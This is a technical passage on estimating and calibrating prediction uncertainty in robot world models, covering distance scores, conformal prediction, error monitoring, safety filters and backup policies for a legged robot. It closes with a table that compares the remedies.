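$$D(x)=\sqrt{(\phi(x)-m)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-m)} .$$

With one feature, $D$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The controller can reject an action when $D$ passes a threshold, or reduce the reward in proportion to $D$. With 256 features, calculating $D$ takes about 66,000 multiplications, roughly a tenth of what one complete ANYmal model needs.

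The score can detect a change in the input only if the features preserve it. If the score used the trunk that averages two knee torques, torques of 40 and 0 newton-metres would get the same score as the recorded 20 and 20. If it used the raw torques, and the difference between them had a standard deviation of 1 newton-metre in the data, the same input would be 40 standard deviations from the recorded one. But raw inputs also contain sensor noise and other details that don't affect the motion, so a harmless change can produce a large score. Khan and Šiljak point out that a score based on image features depends on how a scene looks, which doesn't change when the friction does.

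Even with suitable features, distance from the training data can rank uncertainty wrongly. Suppose an outcome is proportional to an input, all the data lie near an input of 10, and the estimated slope is uncertain by 0.1. The prediction is uncertain by 1 at an input of 10 but by only 0.1 at an input of 1, which is farther from the data. Osband and colleagues use a similar linear problem to make this point about density scores.

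In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, adding distance to disagreement helped in only one of three families of models. In the other two, distance alone had a much lower rank correlation with error than disagreement did (0.52 versus 0.78 for the TD-MPC2 models, and 0.14 versus 0.42 for the LeWorldModel models). All the tests used one measure of distance, so another might do better. Gillis and Trappenberg rate distance-aware networks highly, but their evidence comes mainly from classification, where detecting an unusual image is often the whole task.

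Planning makes a distance score less reliable, because the score for a plan depends on predicted states. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* notes that the planner has already optimised the predicted trajectory to appear to reach the goal, whether or not the real one does. In the recurrent models that *Biased Dreams* examined, rollouts also drifted back to familiar states, so their distance from the data would shrink as the error grew. The score is more trustworthy for the robot's current state and its first action, which don't depend on earlier predictions.

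### Correcting the size with past errors

If the spread ranks errors well but is too small, measured errors can supply the missing factor. Split conformal prediction is a way to choose that factor without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. For predictions $h$ steps ahead, the procedure is:

1. Hold $n$ episodes out of training, and predict $h$ steps ahead once in each.
2. Divide the size of each error by the ensemble's spread, giving scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$.
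3. Sort the scores. For a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, let $q_h$ be the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest.
4. For each new prediction, report the interval $\bar\mu\pm q_h d$, where $d$ is the spread.

Suppose there are nine episodes and the scores at step 100 are 0.9, 1.4, 1.8, 2.1, 2.6, 3.3, 4.0, 5.2 and 7.5. For 80% coverage, $q_{100}$ is the eighth-smallest score, 5.2, because $10\times0.8=8$. If the ensemble's spread is 0.15 metres, the interval extends 0.78 metres to either side. Each prediction length has its own factor. At run time, the correction takes one multiplication per interval.

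The method works if the new episode and the nine old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. This guarantee holds on average over possible sets of episodes, so an unlucky set can give a factor that is too small.

The number of episodes limits the coverage that can be guaranteed. With nine episodes, 95% coverage would require the tenth-smallest score, but there are only nine scores. The engineer would need at least 19 episodes for 95% coverage and 99 for 99%. Counting individual steps instead doesn't solve this, because steps from the same episode resemble each other. Singh, whose separate factors for each prediction length only partly corrected the ANYmal intervals, counts whole episodes for this reason.

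A shift in the physics breaks exchangeability. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, the error rose to 2.79 times its usual value and the spread fell to 0.77 times its usual value. With the same changes here, every score would be 3.6 times as large, and the interval would contain a new outcome only if its score without the shift would have been below about 1.4. Actual coverage would fall from 80% to between 20% and 30%, but the controller would still report 80%.

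The planner can break exchangeability even when the world hasn't changed, because it tends to choose plans that the model rates too highly. The engineer can reduce this problem by calibrating on plans that the planner chose and the robot carried out. Any later change to the model, the penalty weight or the number of candidate plans would change which plans the planner chooses, so the engineer would need new calibration data. If a safety margin has to hold along the whole path and not just at one step, each episode's score should be its largest scaled error over that path.

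Conformal methods can set the threshold for a veto as well as produce intervals. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a threshold that keeps the probability of accepting a failure below a chosen level, provided the data are exchangeable. This controls a more dangerous mistake than UNISafe's threshold, which limits false alarms on familiar drives. However, the conformal threshold requires labelled examples of failures, which may be expensive or unsafe to collect on a real robot.

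### Looking up errors from similar situations

Using one factor per prediction length applies the same adjustment factor to every rollout of that length. HopCast, a method by Shahid and Fleming, instead adapts to the current situation. For each predicted variable, its second network compares that situation with 2,000 stored ones and draws 1,000 of their errors, taking more from the situations it rates as similar. HopCast then corrects the prediction with the average of these errors and uses their range to set the interval.

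An interval made this way can narrow again when a rollout enters a stretch that the model predicts well. In one example on the Lorenz system, HopCast's interval shrank around step 270, while the intervals from two ensemble schemes stayed wide because they carried forward uncertainty from earlier steps. When used in the PETS planner, HopCast achieved about the same reward as a probabilistic ensemble on four tasks, including 7,170 versus 7,100 on half-cheetah.

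HopCast replaces several dynamics models with one, but it needs a separate lookup for each variable. For ANYmal's 45 variables, comparing the current situation with all the stored ones would take about 360,000 multiplications per step, around half the work of one complete model. The networks that encode the situations would add to that. The width of the intervals depends on a setting that Shahid and Fleming tuned by hand. The lookup works only at the time step it was trained on, and it still uses errors from stored situations when the current situation is unlike any of them.

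Rolling out each ensemble member separately accounts for accumulated error without needing data on past errors, and on ANYmal it closed much of the gap between predicted uncertainty and actual error. The resulting spread still can't show the error that all members share, so a controller that needs a margin in metres would have to calibrate it.

### Monitoring the observed error

When the physics changes, the observed prediction error can rise while the spread falls, as it did on the slippery floor. Cao and Bansal use that error to make a safety filter more cautious while the robot runs. At each step, the filter:

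1. compares the predicted latent state $\hat z_t$ with the state $z_t$ that the encoder infers from the new image, and records the distance $e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert$;
2. sets a radius from the errors recorded so far;
3. searches the ball of that radius around the next predicted state for the point with the lowest safety value;
4. switches to the backup policy if that value is below a threshold.

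The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference. The filter aims for a fraction $\alpha$ of errors to exceed the radius, and adjusts a working value $\alpha_t$ after each step:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. The next radius is roughly the recorded error that a fraction $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ of past errors fall below. Cao and Bansal set $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, so each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. After five misses in a row from the starting value, $\alpha_t$ reaches zero and the radius goes to its upper limit. On an arm that runs at 15 steps a second, this takes a third of a second.

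Without an upper limit on the radius, the fraction of misses (errors that exceed the radius) over $T$ steps would differ from 20% by at most $17/T$, which is 17 percentage points for 100 steps and 1.7 for 1,000. That bound doesn't require exchangeability, so it would hold even in unfamiliar conditions such as ice. But an unlimited radius would include latent states that match no possible situation, so Cao and Bansal cap it at a value from familiar trajectories. Their guarantee for the capped version does require exchangeability. With the settings from their simulated arm, the fraction of misses is at most 30% plus $17/T$, with at least 95% probability. This doesn't guarantee safety, because the misses could all occur just before a collision.

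The experiments are more encouraging than the guarantee. In one task, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the world model had only its ordinary errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures of the methods tested and completed about as many attempts as the others. When they changed the model's time step or delayed its images, the filter completed the most attempts. UNISafe had fewer failures but left many more attempts unfinished.

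Cao and Bansal also replayed recorded attempts in which a real arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. With delayed images, their filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best competing filter. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe also rescued many, so their filter's advantage depended on the kind of fault. Each condition had 20 failed and 20 successful recordings.

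Searching for the worst nearby state slows the filter. It took about 40 milliseconds per step on a powerful graphics card, compared with 17 for UNISafe. That fits within the arm's 67-millisecond cycle but not within ANYmal's 20-millisecond cycle.

The monitor must compare predictions with observations, not with other outputs of the same model. ACoFi, another filter that adapts during use, compares a learned safety value with an updated estimate of that value. The difference stayed at zero for several steps after the simulated car suddenly began driving 1.5 times as fast, because both values came from the same wrong dynamics.

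### Allowing for the delay

An observed error arrives only after an action, so the safety margin has to cover the distance the robot travels before it can respond. If an alarm takes $n$ steps of length $\Delta t$, and the robot moves at speed $v$ and brakes at rate $a$, that distance is

$$v\,n\,\Delta t+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 0.5 metres per second, the robot travels 0.10 metres if the alarm takes ten of ANYmal's steps to trigger. Braking at 2 metres per second squared adds 0.06 metres. If ice reduces the braking to 0.5 metres per second squared, it adds 0.25 metres instead, for a total of 0.35 metres. The engineer has to choose the stopping distance in advance for the worst surface the robot might meet, because the monitor can't identify the surface before the robot reaches it.

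### Inferring the current physics

A monitor makes the controller more cautious but doesn't improve the prediction. A model that can infer the current friction or load from recent motion could also improve the prediction. The engineer trains it on many values of the property, with enough history for the model to tell them apart. Khan and Šiljak note that a model trained on varying friction could learn to identify it. They argue that the model must also be designed so that the predictor uses how objects respond to the robot's actions. Jin and Chou gave their model test pushes that cut its error by about 12%, which is modest evidence that this can work.

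Using a longer history makes the estimate more accurate but delays it. Suppose a block slides freely at 0.50 metres per second and slows to 0.45 after a tenth of a second. Its deceleration is 0.5 metres per second squared, and dividing by gravity gives a friction coefficient of about 0.05. If each speed measurement has an error of 0.02 metres per second, the estimated deceleration is uncertain by 0.28, more than half its value. Measuring over half a second reduces the uncertainty to 0.06, but the block slides about 0.2 metres in that time.

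A controller can also reweight the existing members, giving more weight to those that predicted recent steps well. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* describes a belief over members that can start with equal weights. Reweighting helps if one member resembles the new physics. But suppose the robot slips to 0.30 metres per second when one member predicted 0.35 and the rest about 0.51. With noise of 0.03, a single observation would shift almost all the weight to the first member. The weighted spread would then fall to nearly zero, although that member is still wrong by 0.05.

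Inference also fails when recent motion carries no information about the property, or when the new physics lies outside the range used in training. Stiffness, for example, cannot be inferred from a free glide. The controller should therefore check an inferred value against the next observed errors. If they stay large, it should treat the value as wrong and return to wide margins.

### Testing the fallback

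Vetoes, rechecks and alarms all hand control to something else, which may be no safer than what it replaces. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) tested learned backup policies for a car among other cars. The ordinary policy alone broke the safety rules in 46% of trials. A very cautious threshold switched to the backup policy earlier, but this brought it into unfamiliar states, where it sometimes behaved unsafely. One of the five filters was especially prone to this. The proposed solution combines all five and then uses conformal prediction to check the safety of the complete system. This check again depends on the test conditions matching those in use.

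The ordinary policy must also be able to resume the task when it regains control. Cao and Bansal attribute the unfinished attempts under their filter to a policy that had never learned to continue after an interruption. An engineer should therefore start tests of the backup in the states where alarms occur, including those with changed physics, and continue them until the robot has resumed its task or stopped safely. For a walking robot, the backup might be a slow gait or a crouch, tested on several surfaces, whose simple dynamics don't depend on the suspect model.

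### Remedies and the losses they address

| Loss | Remedy | Extra cost at run time | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few members | Recheck ten plans with three more members | 900 evaluations after a screening of 60,000, and a second pass of 30 steps | Errors that all members share |
| Shared error off the data | Fixed random priors | A small network per member | Errors larger than the chosen prior |
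| Shared error off the data | Training that rewards disagreement | None | Inputs unlike the artificial ones |
| Shared error off the data | Varied designs | Little, but harder to run in one batch | Errors common to all the designs |
| Shared error off the data | Distance from the training data | About a tenth of one ANYmal model | Changes the features discard; new physics with familiar inputs |
| Accumulated error | Separate rollouts | Most of the computation that a shared trunk saves | Shared error |
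| Accumulated and shared error | Conformal scale for each prediction length | One multiplication per interval | Shifts in the physics or in the planner's choices |
| Accumulated and shared error | Lookup of past errors | About half of one ANYmal model, plus encoders | Situations unlike those in memory |
| Changed physics | Monitor of observed error | 40 ms per step instead of 17 ms in Cao and Bansal's filter | Harm done before the alarm |
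| Changed physics | Inference from recent motion | A longer input or repeated fitting | Properties the motion doesn't reveal, or values outside the training range |
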